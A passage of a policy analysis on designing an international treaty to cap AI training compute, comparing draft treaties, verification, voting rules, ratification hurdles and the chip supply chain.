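Compute is also an imperfect guide to a model's ability. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the researcher Sara Hooker calls thresholds fixed in law "shortsighted" for this kind of reason.

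Developers can also stay below a threshold on purpose. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways: adapting a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, enlarging an already trained model, and spending more compute when the model runs. A model might need 10²⁶ FLOP of training to answer well at the first attempt, but only 10²⁴ if it can reason for longer or try many times. Neither the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP nor the US threshold of 10²⁶, since revoked, counted the compute used to run a model.

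The treaty must even define what counts as an operation. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) counts 32-bit operations. Developers mostly train in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, which are less precise but faster, so on a literal reading almost none of the operations in a huge training run might count. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

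### Dangerous capabilities found by tests

A rule limiting a model's capabilities would address the danger directly. Scher and colleagues would prefer such a rule, but it could take effect only after training had begun, when evaluators can test saved copies of the model. Public safety institutes are the most likely to run these tests, because the most sensitive ones require access to the model's inner workings.

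Test results are hard to turn into a legal finding. Scholefield and colleagues report that changing the wording of a question can alter a score considerably, and that Britain's AI Security Institute says its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also summarise Luca Righetti's argument that a model unable to answer questions about biology probably cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous. Righetti wants tests that would convince a sceptical government, such as a controlled trial of whether a model enables people without training to do harm. Such a trial would take far longer than a set of written questions.

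A model that looked harmless in tests last year may look dangerous today because somebody has found a better way to prompt it. By then copies may exist elsewhere, since even the largest open models take up only about one terabyte (Barnett, *The Closing Window*, 2026). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rejects tests as the main trigger for a pause because they cannot cover every risk. It would use them to adjust the compute threshold, which seems their best role in a treaty.

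### Release without a licence

Medicines regulators let companies develop a drug and then decide whether they may sell it. A treaty could treat AI models the same way. The licensing authority could test the finished model and examine the developer's security before the public gained access. Cloud companies know who rents their machines, so they could help national regulators check compliance.

A licence requirement for releasing models does not cover models that developers use only in-house or models that are stolen. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once its parameters are public, people can run it on their own machines without permission.

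Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control models in use. Companies already operate the underlying technology for fifteen of them, but none of the twenty is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Licensing that works well as national regulation of companies can therefore still fail in a treaty between states.

### Named uses

Governments usually find it easier to forbid particular uses of AI. The MIRI draft describes a possible run-up to the full treaty in which the United States and China would declare certain purposes off limits and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, financial systems, health care or election networks. This promise would not require inspectors in data centres, and better algorithms would not make it obsolete.

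However, there is little to measure before a breach. A model that finds security holes for a bank can also find them for an attacker, and the victim discovers the misuse only when the attack comes. Investigators would then have to prove who was responsible and that AI played a part.

Like a ban based on purpose, a ban on uses misses accidents. Scher and colleagues point out that the international ban on blinding laser weapons does not cover testing or accidentally making one, but such a laser blinds nobody until a soldier fires it.

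### Three treaty texts

Miotti's treaty is the simplest of the three most relevant texts. It sets a global cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and requires states to regulate developers starting at 10²¹ FLOP. States must also prohibit human-level AI and anything beyond it, but the treaty includes no test for either.

The cap applies to possessing and using AI systems as well as developing them. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues, and had released many of them to the public. Miotti's treaty would therefore oblige governments to stop people from running models they had already downloaded.

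The "conditional" treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025 bans nothing in advance. National AI safety institutes, rather than the treaty, set a compute threshold above which developers must accept audits of their models, security and management. The institutes also test each model above the threshold at intervals during development. If they find an unacceptable risk, the state must make sure that the developer pauses. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it makes no exception for an international laboratory.

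This text leaves the burden of proof unclear. It calls for the institutes to be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but requires a pause only if they find that it does. Tests are still so immature that audits will often support neither conclusion. Drafters should specify what happens in those cases, because that default could matter more than the threshold.

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires supervision of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Before a supervised run, the developer must submit its code, data and compute estimate, and it may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. The treaty organisation can make exceptions for safe purposes such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

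The draft also limits post-training, the further training of an existing model, for instance to improve its reasoning. Because nobody can recall models that are already public, people may keep running them, but may not modify them using more than 10²³ FLOP. Article II applies this limit to each run and does not specify whether successive runs on one model add up, so a developer might try to split a large job into several smaller ones.

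| | Miotti | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues (MIRI draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned in advance | systems above 10²⁴ FLOP; human-level AI | nothing | training above 10²⁴ FLOP; post-training above 10²³ |
| Supervised | from 10²¹ FLOP | above a threshold set by safety institutes | training from 10²² FLOP |
| Existing models above the cap | banned | no cap | people may run them |
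| Research | not restricted | not restricted | partly banned |

### A limit that has to fall

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability about threefold a year, and Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. If the compute needed falls by a factor r each year, a limit L has to fall after t years to

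L / rᵗ.

At a threefold yearly rate, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP must drop after three years to 10²⁴ / 27, or about 3.7 × 10²², to forbid the same ability. The table's last column shows how long it would take, if the parties keep the limit unchanged, before a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match the largest known training run, Grok 4's. The research group Epoch AI puts that run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

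| Yearly fall in compute needed | Limit after three years, for constant ability | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP matches 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| threefold | 3.7 × 10²² | 5.7 years |
| tenfold | 10²¹ | 2.7 years |
| sixtyfold | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 years |

These rates come from years in which laboratories could test ideas on ever larger machines, so progress might slow under a cap. Progress can also come in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another gain of that size would require the parties to lower a limit of 10²⁴ to about 1.4 × 10²³ at once.

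As the threshold falls, the number of chips that people may keep without monitoring must fall too. The MIRI draft allows up to 16 H100-equivalents, which would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations but only 27 days to perform 3.7 × 10²². To preserve the two-year delay at the lower threshold, the parties would have to cut the allowance to about 0.6 of an H100, and inspectors would have to look for single machines.

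A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is also far below current practice. Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. A commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* roughly estimates 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit, for Anthropic's Mythos and another new model, Spud. The estimate multiplies a plausible number of chips by three months of work.

The gap is even wider for post-training, where the limit of 10²³ FLOP is 0.02% of Grok 4's training compute. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a task, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The draft would forbid fine-tuning Grok 4 with the full 1%, but it might allow a small, targeted adjustment.

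The longer the parties negotiate, the further the cap falls below the compute used to train frontier models. Epoch AI finds that this compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the parties also cut their proposed limit threefold a year, to hold the ability of permitted models constant as training becomes more efficient, the ratio between the two grows fifteenfold a year. If they leave the limit unchanged, it allows more capable models over time. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, developers could match that model with 10²⁴ FLOP after about 15 months, so the draft's cap may already allow new models as good as DeepSeek-R1.

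Belfield instead describes a threshold that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and rises, so that it covers only a few frontier systems. If it stayed at 10²⁶, the regulator would soon have many models to oversee. The first model above that level appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A rising threshold suits a duty to report or undergo extra checks, but a ban on a dangerous ability needs a falling one, because a dangerous model does not become safer when a rival builds a stronger one.

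### Can people go on running existing models?

The MIRI draft allows existing models to be run, based on a judgement in its notes from August 2025 that they did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence substantially closer just by running. If they could, a state might obey every limit on training while using the models in its data centres to find more efficient ways to train. The treaty would then have to control inference too, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive.

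By September 2026 that judgement looked much weaker. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Epoch AI reported in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month.

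None of these figures measures how much faster research has become. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, and spending on agents measures only how much they are used. As a crude estimate, if the 26% of work Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now takes none, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). If efficiency gains sped up equally, a threefold yearly improvement would become about 4.4-fold. This effect is moderate, but if Claude led 75% of the work, the same formula would make research four times as fast.

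The assumption may still hold for the public models of 2025 that the drafters had seen, but a treaty concluded now should not extend it to the best models of 2026. Barnett, also at MIRI, still treated existing systems as not catastrophically dangerous in August 2026. However, his definition of that term includes any model that can substantially help to develop a dangerous successor, and the companies' reports a month later suggest that some models are getting close to it. As remedies, he discusses having inspectors look for forbidden work such as AI research, or verify that chips run only approved models. Either remedy would have to cover even small clusters.

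### Whether to ban research

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on better AI chips and on methods for spreading a training run over many unmonitored sites. A division of the treaty organisation would sort this research into controlled work, which states must monitor, and prohibited work, which nobody may fund, teach, publish or carry out. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, would remain unrestricted.

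The case for a ban rests on the weaknesses of compute limits. The draft is meant to support a halt that could last for decades, but even at the slowest rate in the table, developers could match Grok 4 under a fixed cap within six years. If the parties kept lowering the cap instead, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would certainly be wrong. A compute limit would also fail to restrict a different approach to AI that needed few chips. Barnett expects that governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

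The most obvious objection is that the state would be censoring science. American law offers a precedent. Since 1946 it has treated information about nuclear weapons as restricted from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. Courts have not settled whether this is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

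AI research is also harder to separate into safe and dangerous parts. A method for training a medical model on less data may work equally well for a general-purpose one, and a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as both safety research and an improvement in ability.

Enforcement would depend on monitoring researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 AI researchers, of whom probably a few hundred are critical to frontier models. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in organisations of particular concern. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach unnoticed. They also accept that a repressive government could abuse the power to track researchers. As AI systems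 take over more of the research, interviews will reveal less of it.

The longer the halt is meant to last, the more a treaty needs the ban on research. If research makes training three times as efficient each year, the parties could leave it unrestricted during a two-year pause and lower the compute limit ninefold, to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. If efficiency rises sixtyfold each year, they would have to lower the limit 3,600-fold, which is hardly practical. A halt of several decades would probably fail at either rate without limits on research.

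Two parts of the MIRI scheme are easier to defend than the rest. A ban on methods designed to evade monitoring protects inspections that the parties have already accepted, and it affects fewer researchers. The list of approved techniques lets inspectors enforce some of the research limits by reading the code of supervised training runs, without surveilling researchers.

### Changing the numbers without a new treaty

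A threshold that suits 2026 will be wrong within a few years, and amending a treaty is slow. States have never amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Drafters therefore often put the obligation in the main text and the details in an annex. An article might forbid training above "the limit in Annex A", while the annex gives the figure. A state that ratifies the treaty accepts the article, the current annex and a simpler procedure for changing the annex. Later changes to the annex bind the state without another ratification. States update the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of chemicals in this way.

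The MIRI draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip and many monitoring details to annexes that are not yet written. It sets the compute thresholds in Article II, but lets the organisation's technical staff change them, subject to a veto by the leading powers. The staff can change the number of unmonitored chips allowed and the boundaries of restricted research by the same procedure. In an emergency, a change takes effect immediately and lapses after thirty days unless those powers approve it. Changes to the treaty's basic purposes require a formal amendment.

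Tests of models from supervised training runs would provide the evidence for changing the compute limit. If a model trained with 10²³ FLOP can do what used to take 10²⁴, the limit is too high.

The cap's accuracy also depends on how often the parties review this evidence. Miotti would have them review the cap at least once a year. At a threefold annual rate, a cap reviewed only once a year would be three times too high just before each meeting. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, suggest that regulators may need to revise thresholds every couple of months, which would reduce the error to about 20%.

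Governments may object that an annex commits them to limits they have not seen. A state that accepted 10²⁴ FLOP could be bound by 10²² a few years later. To reassure them, the main text could set a floor below which the limit cannot fall without a formal amendment. The annex could also schedule cuts, such as dividing the limit by three each year unless the parties decide otherwise. Then, even if the leading powers failed to agree on a revision, the limit would keep falling as developers needed less compute to train equally capable models. Under a fixed limit, developers could train more capable models each year without breaching the treaty.

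## Setting up the organisation and its powers

A compute limit has to be lowered as training methods improve, and an international organisation may lower it only if states have given it that power. It also needs power from states to enter a data centre or stop a training run. In 1993 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful. The court declined to answer in 1996 because states had set up the WHO to deal with health, and its mandate did not cover the legality of weapons.

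The International Court of Justice accepts some powers that a treaty leaves unwritten. In 1949 it held that the UN could claim compensation for staff killed on duty, because the UN could hardly do its work otherwise. But a government that wants to keep inspectors out will read a mandate narrowly, so drafters should write down every power that a powerful state might dispute.

### Legal forms

The quickest option is for the UN General Assembly to create the body, which takes only a resolution. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Assembly set up the scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue this way in August 2025. Such a body would include every country, but the Assembly can only make recommendations to states, so inspectors could enter a country only with that country's consent. The same limit would apply to the independent oversight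 that, according to The Brussels Times, Guterres wants for the framework he proposed in Barbados. The Assembly plans an informal meeting on AI on 15 December. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026) reports that governments still have not settled who would have the power to enforce rules.

People who ask for a "UN agency" often mean something like the WHO or the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Each has its own treaty, members and budget, and is linked to the UN by an agreement, so states would still have to ratify a treaty to create a similar body for AI. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* recommends ICAO as a better model than the nuclear regime because AI, like aviation, is already part of daily life. ICAO's council adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless most member states object. A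 state that cannot follow a standard may notify the others and depart from it. This opt-out is tolerable for airport lighting but would not be for a limit on AI training, because a state that used it would be the one the others most needed to bind.

The UN Security Council can bind every member state without the approval of national parliaments. In 1991 it created a commission to search Iraq for forbidden weapons, and in 2004 it ordered all states to pass laws keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. A resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, so either the United States or China could block the creation of an AI inspectorate or, later, measures against itself. A resolution would be most useful after the two had reached a deal, to extend it to all other states.

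A new treaty organisation takes longer to set up, but states can give it whatever powers they like. If those powers are modest, states can agree to found it within about a year. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Cuba and ten African countries (AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026)). Iran joined in August and later proposed a department for AI ethics at the organisation's first summit (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). The aims that Xinhua reports are cooperation, governance and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", which are much easier to agree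 on than a cap on training would be.

Singapore has proposed a halfway step, a UN framework convention. According to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026), the country's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thinks it is too late to ask for a pause but wants institutions that can set safeguards and standards. A framework convention contains general duties and a procedure for meeting, and states add hard limits later in protocols. States added the Montreal Protocol to the 1985 ozone convention after two and a half years, but the 1992 climate convention had no binding emission cuts in force until 2005. A delay that long would be far too slow for AI.

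The remaining form is a council of the United States and China with a technical staff. The two countries have only the beginnings of one, a new dialogue meant to cover methods for testing models before release and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Bessent did not say in November whether the channel was working (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026). The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) points out that the Cold War hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, but nobody has defined an AI incident.

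### Three designs compared

*International AI Institutions* counted 49 proposals for new AI bodies. Three designs cover most of the range of powers an enforceable treaty could give its organisation.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposed the lightest form of organisation. An International AI Organization would set standards for how states oversee AI and would certify whole jurisdictions, not companies or models. Certified states would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified states, and could stop selling chips to those states. The organisation could require both bans for certification, so a state that broke either one could not stay certified.

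Aviation already works partly like this. The American aviation regulator rates other countries' regulators, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add routes to the United States. The proposed AI arrangement would need few international inspectors, because each government would supervise its own companies. But it is designed for civilian AI, and a government could keep its certificate while hiding an AI project of its own.

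Belfield's International AI Agency is closer to the IAEA. Its mandate would be both to spread the benefits of AI and to check that states keep to agreed safeguards. He expects it to grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes. The institutes would first test frontier models together, then agree on safeguards and begin to monitor compliance, and finally try out audits of data centres. The agency would therefore gain its right to inspect last. Governments could stop at any stage that worked badly.

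The MIRI draft gives its organisation much more power from the start. Article III sets up an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The council at first consists only of the United States and China. The technical body, under a director-general, tracks chips, monitors their use and classifies research.

| | Trager and colleagues | IAEA-like agency (Belfield) | MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) |
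|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | how states regulate civilian AI | national rules and, later, data centres | chips, training runs and research |
| Who has the last word | states, through their trade rules | a board of states, if it copies the IAEA | the United States and China, by consensus |
| Who can stop a training run | national regulators | national regulators | national regulators and the technical body |
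| Reason to join | access to markets and chips | access to chips and a share of the benefits | permission to own large chip clusters |
| Main weakness | a state can hide its own projects | inspection rights come late | either power can block an inspection of itself |

### Who votes, and what happens in a deadlock

Most treaty organisations have an assembly of all parties, a smaller council and a staff. The council usually makes the urgent decisions, so states argue hardest about its seats. The IAEA gives 13 of the 35 seats on its Board to states chosen for their advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's member states elect the other 22. The leading nuclear states are therefore almost always on the Board, but none has a veto. An AI agency could similarly reserve seats for the states with the most computing capacity or the most important chip factories.

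In the MIRI draft, the council adopts the budget, sets policy and appoints the director-general for four years, renewable once. It can act only by consensus, and each council member may veto any decision of the technical body. The draft has no voting assembly. The council may invite other parties to join its debates and may show them sensitive information, but they cannot vote.

In an emergency, the director-general may change the limits alone, but the change lasts only thirty days unless the council approves it. A developer that opposes a lower limit can therefore wait a month and hope that its government objects. Article III leaves open whether a council member may use its general veto during those thirty days, and whether the director-general may renew the order when it expires. A final text would have to settle both questions, because the answers determine whether the director-general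 can act alone.

Scher and colleagues argue that consensus protects the treaty from short-term pressure to relax it, because neither power can loosen a limit alone. Consensus does protect the limit itself, but as methods improve, an unchanged limit allows more capable models each year, so a deadlock gradually loosens the treaty. The budget and the choice of director-general also require consensus, so if Washington and Beijing cannot agree on one of them, the organisation will lack either funding or a leader.

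The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published a quite different constitution two months earlier, in September 2025, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It. All parties would meet in a conference at least once a year, and each would have one vote. The council would have 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others elected by region for two-year terms. It would try to reach consensus on the staff's proposals, but after 24 hours a majority could decide. Appointing or recalling the director-general would require a two-thirds majority.

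Under the September rules, an inspection of an American site would need at most eight votes of fifteen. If Britain and France voted with the United States, and China and Russia against it, the ten elected members would decide. The majority rule makes deadlock less likely, but it would also let a coalition of smaller states force an inspection of the most sensitive American or Chinese buildings, so neither government would be likely to ratify the September version. They might accept the November draft because it removes the majority rule, but without that rule the treaty would be less useful against them.

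### Orders to stop

International organisations usually address their decisions to states, which then order their companies to comply. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor outside national waters, offers a precedent for faster action. Its council can issue emergency orders to suspend operations that threaten serious harm to the marine environment.

The MIRI draft lets the technical body pause a supervised training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals worrying abilities. It also requires written approval before any supervised run starts. American and Chinese inspectors must be on site, and either can refuse or demand changes.

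This gives each government leverage over the other. If China obstructed inspectors, the American inspectors could stop approving Chinese training runs. But either government could also withhold approval in an unrelated dispute, such as one over tariffs. A developer in Brazil or France would also need approval from both, although its own government would have no say over American or Chinese runs. The treaty could reduce abuse by listing the grounds for refusal and letting a run begin if the inspectors cite none of them within, for example, ten days.

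### Inspections that the inspected state can block

Under Article X of the MIRI draft, any party can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but the council must approve it by consensus. If Chinese intelligence found signs of a hidden data centre in Nevada and China requested an inspection, the American council member could block it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it.

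The other rules for challenge inspections are stricter than those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision, and officials may search people and vehicles that leave in the meantime. Each party can face up to 20 challenge inspections a year. But the inspected party must also approve the inspectors, which gives it another chance to delay the inspection.

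Scher and colleagues answer that the United States and China would not depend on the council, because each would run its own verification effort, based on its intelligence services, and the technical body would give both countries everything it learned, unfiltered. They think both governments would insist on doing their own analysis anyway.

The answer is fairly strong for declared data centres, which the draft opens to inspection and monitoring in any case. It is weaker for secret ones, where inspectors have most often been needed. Satellites may find a suspicious building with a large power supply, but they cannot show what its chips are computing. Other governments suspected Iraq and Syria for years but could not confirm their suspicions until inspectors got inside. The answer also does little for countries that lack an intelligence service comparable to that of the United States. If Kenya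 suspected an American laboratory, it would need the consent of the United States to get an inspection.

Barring the accused state from voting would leave the other power to decide alone. The United States and Russia ran their nuclear inspections this way under New START, which entitled each side to a set number of visits a year and gave the host no vote on them. An AI treaty could likewise make a fixed number of challenge inspections automatic and require the council's approval only beyond that number. The draft's cap of 20 a year already limits how far one side could use visits to harass the other.

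### Staff and money

The IAEA has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year. An AI inspectorate might need a similar staff and budget. Suppose it keeps two inspectors on duty around the clock at each of 300 large data centres. Covering shifts and holidays would take about ten people per site, or 3,000 inspectors in total. At $150,000 each, they would cost $450 million a year. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so the same money would buy roughly 14,000 chips. The site and salary figures are invented, but they suggest that cost is not a good reason to go without inspectors. Hiring may be harder than funding, because people who can read training code can earn far more at the companies they would inspect.

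Under the MIRI draft, only the council's members pay, which at first means two governments. They could agree on a budget quickly, but if one stopped paying, the organisation might lose half its income. The September version spreads the cost over all parties on a scale based on the UN's. The United States and China together pay about 42% of the UN's regular budget, so the treaty organisation would still depend on them, but less than under the MIRI draft. The organisation could also accept voluntary contributions for AI safety research.

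### Entry into force: the warning of the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996. Nearly 180 states have ratified it, but it is still not in force because it requires ratification by all 44 states listed in the treaty, which had nuclear reactors and had taken part in the negotiations. Several governments wanted to be sure that India, Pakistan and Israel would be bound. India objected to being on the list and has never signed, and neither have Pakistan and North Korea. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

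If a treaty can take effect only once every state on a list has ratified it, each of those states has a veto. If each of 44 states independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all would ratify would be 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10%. With eight states it would be 66%, and with two it would be 90%. In practice, governments' decisions are not independent. Many wait to see what their rivals do, which can lower the chance further. China is widely expected not to ratify the nuclear test ban until the United States does.

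Even so, the treaty's preparatory organisation in Vienna runs a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors, which detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. But its inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force. An AI organisation could likewise start registering chips and training inspectors before its own treaty enters into force, though it would not yet have the right to enter data centres.

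The Chemical Weapons Convention required ratification by any 65 states, rather than by a list of named ones, and entered into force 180 days after the 65th ratification. The date helped its supporters in Washington, because a country that joined late would miss the selection of the first council and inspectors. The Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect. A number alone would not work for AI, because 65 countries without large data centres could bring a treaty into force without affecting the AI race. The IAEA's Statute combined the two methods, requiring 18 ratifications, including three from a group of five leading nuclear states. An AI treaty could require ratification by the United States, China and a few other states, including at least two of the main suppliers of chip-making equipment.

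Under the MIRI draft, parties have 120 days from entry into force to gather their chips in declared sites. A slow ratification would give them much longer to hide some. To avoid this delay, the two leading powers could agree to apply the declaration rules provisionally from the day they sign, as treaty law allows. Governments applied the world's main trade agreement, the GATT, provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

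### The Senate and the Standing Committee

In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty only after two thirds of the senators present have approved it. If all 100 vote, 34 can defeat it. The Senate approved the chemical weapons ban by 74 to 26 in 1997, but rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999, with 48 in favour and 51 against. Under President Trump's present policy, an AI treaty would not reach the Senate. Under a more willing president, other disputes with Beijing could still complicate its approval. VOA lists Taiwan, trade, Chinese investment and human rights as issues that could lead to pressure from Congress.

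A president can avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote in two ways. Congress can approve an agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did in 1972 with the first Soviet-American agreement limiting nuclear missiles. The president can also make an agreement alone, but a successor can leave it just as easily, as happened with the Iran deal. However, American law forbids the president to accept militarily significant limits on armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress. Lawyers would argue over whether AI chips are armaments, but an agreement that covered military data centres would probably have to be approved in one of those two ways.

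The Senate can also weaken the treaties it approves. It attached 28 conditions to the chemical weapons convention, and the law Congress passed in 1998 to implement the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. The convention contains no such exception. An AI treaty should require each party to submit its implementing law to the organisation before its membership takes effect, so that the other parties can object to such a clause.

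China's cabinet, the State Council, reviews a treaty and sends it to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. The committee has about 175 members, meets roughly every two months and decides by a simple majority. The president then ratifies the treaty. The Communist Party's leadership makes the real decision beforehand, so ratification could take weeks if Xi Jinping wanted the treaty. If he did not, the committee could never vote on it. The government sent the committee the nuclear test-ban treaty more than twenty years ago, and the committee has not approved it.

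Both countries would also need new laws to move privately owned chips into monitored buildings, license large training runs and punish forbidden research. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use its power to take private property for public purposes, which the constitution allows only with fair compensation. Because AI chips are expensive, this compensation could cost far more than the inspectors.

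### How Taiwan could be bound

TSMC, the company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is based in Taiwan. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and Taiwan has no seat at the UN. China would not let Taiwan sign the treaty as a state, but the treaty would fail if it did not cover Taiwan's factories.

Taiwan says it considers itself bound by the principles of the NPT, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Citing this precedent, Scher and colleagues propose that Taiwan make a similar declaration about AI and accept both routine and challenge inspections.

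The IAEA arrangement has lasted for more than half a century, but Taiwan had less to fear from it. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would give China everything it learned inside TSMC's factories. Taiwan would have no vote on the council and no right to object, yet it would be opening its most valuable industry to a government that threatens to take the island by force. An agreement for Taiwan would need its own confidentiality rule, under which inspectors report the number, type and recipients of the chips that leave the factory, but not how the factory makes them.

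Taiwan also takes part in some organisations under other names. It belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory" and to the body that manages tuna fishing in the western Pacific as a "fishing entity", which can agree in writing to be bound by the body's rules and take part in its decisions. China is a member of both. An AI treaty could create a similar category for chip-producing territories. Beijing would surely bargain over the wording, but it has accepted such arrangements where it wanted the organisation to work.

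### Speed against the charge of a duopoly

The Tribune complains that Washington and Beijing offer only "a duopoly's switchboard", while the middle powers want institutions open to every country. It warns that talks about stability between the two could turn into rules for everyone else. Guterres likewise said in Shanghai in July that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

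The MIRI draft gives them good grounds for the complaint. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect for every party once the council agrees, whereas an amendment to the NPT would bind only the states that ratified it. Other parties can attend a review conference every three years and can make suggestions, which the council need not adopt. A party that rejected a US-Chinese amendment could leave the AI treaty with 12 months' notice, but Article XV would require it to give up or disable all its large chip clusters first.

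Scher and colleagues defend the small council as realistic because most frontier AI development takes place in two countries, and because the organisation can change its rules faster when fewer governments have to agree. They expect the council to grow, and deliberately leave the choice of new members to negotiations. Research gives some support for starting small, since treaties negotiated among very few countries did better on average.

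Yet two members can act quickly only while they agree, and they could agree on the wrong thing. If both governments decided that their laboratories needed a limit ten times higher, no other party could stop them, although a loss of control would harm everyone. Less powerful states have some means to resist. The two powers would need the Netherlands' help to control the supply of chips, because the company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines is based there. The Netherlands supports the Call for Control, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026). India has joined neither the Call nor China's new organisation, and in The Tribune's view, competition between the United States and China gives it room to bargain.

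A better bargain would use different voting rules for different decisions. The United States and China would each have the right to inspect the other, and together they could tighten a limit without anyone else's approval. Raising a limit, amending the treaty or refusing another party's request for an inspection would require both their agreement and a majority of a wider council, on which the chip-supplying states would have permanent seats and other states elected ones. Both powers would keep their veto over weaker rules and lose only the power to block inspections of themselves. They would probably resist losing it, but if they kept it, they would be asking other countries to give up large AI projects on the word of the two governments that run most of them.

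## Who controls the AI chip supply chain

The United States and China lead in frontier AI, but neither can make an advanced AI chip alone. American firms design most of these chips, a Dutch firm builds the machines that print them, a Taiwanese firm manufactures them, and South Korean firms supply most of the memory. Several of these stages are chokepoints, meaning that the few firms or states that control them can cut others off.

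### From design software to data centre

Engineers lay out a chip's tens of billions of transistors with software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, which together have about three quarters of the market. All three have their headquarters in the United States, though a German group owns Siemens EDA. In May 2025 the US government told them to stop supplying China, then lifted the ban about six weeks later as part of a trade deal.

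Nvidia designs most AI chips. Epoch AI attributed more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity at the start of 2026 to Nvidia's chips, and much of the rest to chips that Google and Amazon design themselves. A good team can design a chip in two or three years, but replacing the programming tools that Nvidia's customers have used since 2007 takes longer.

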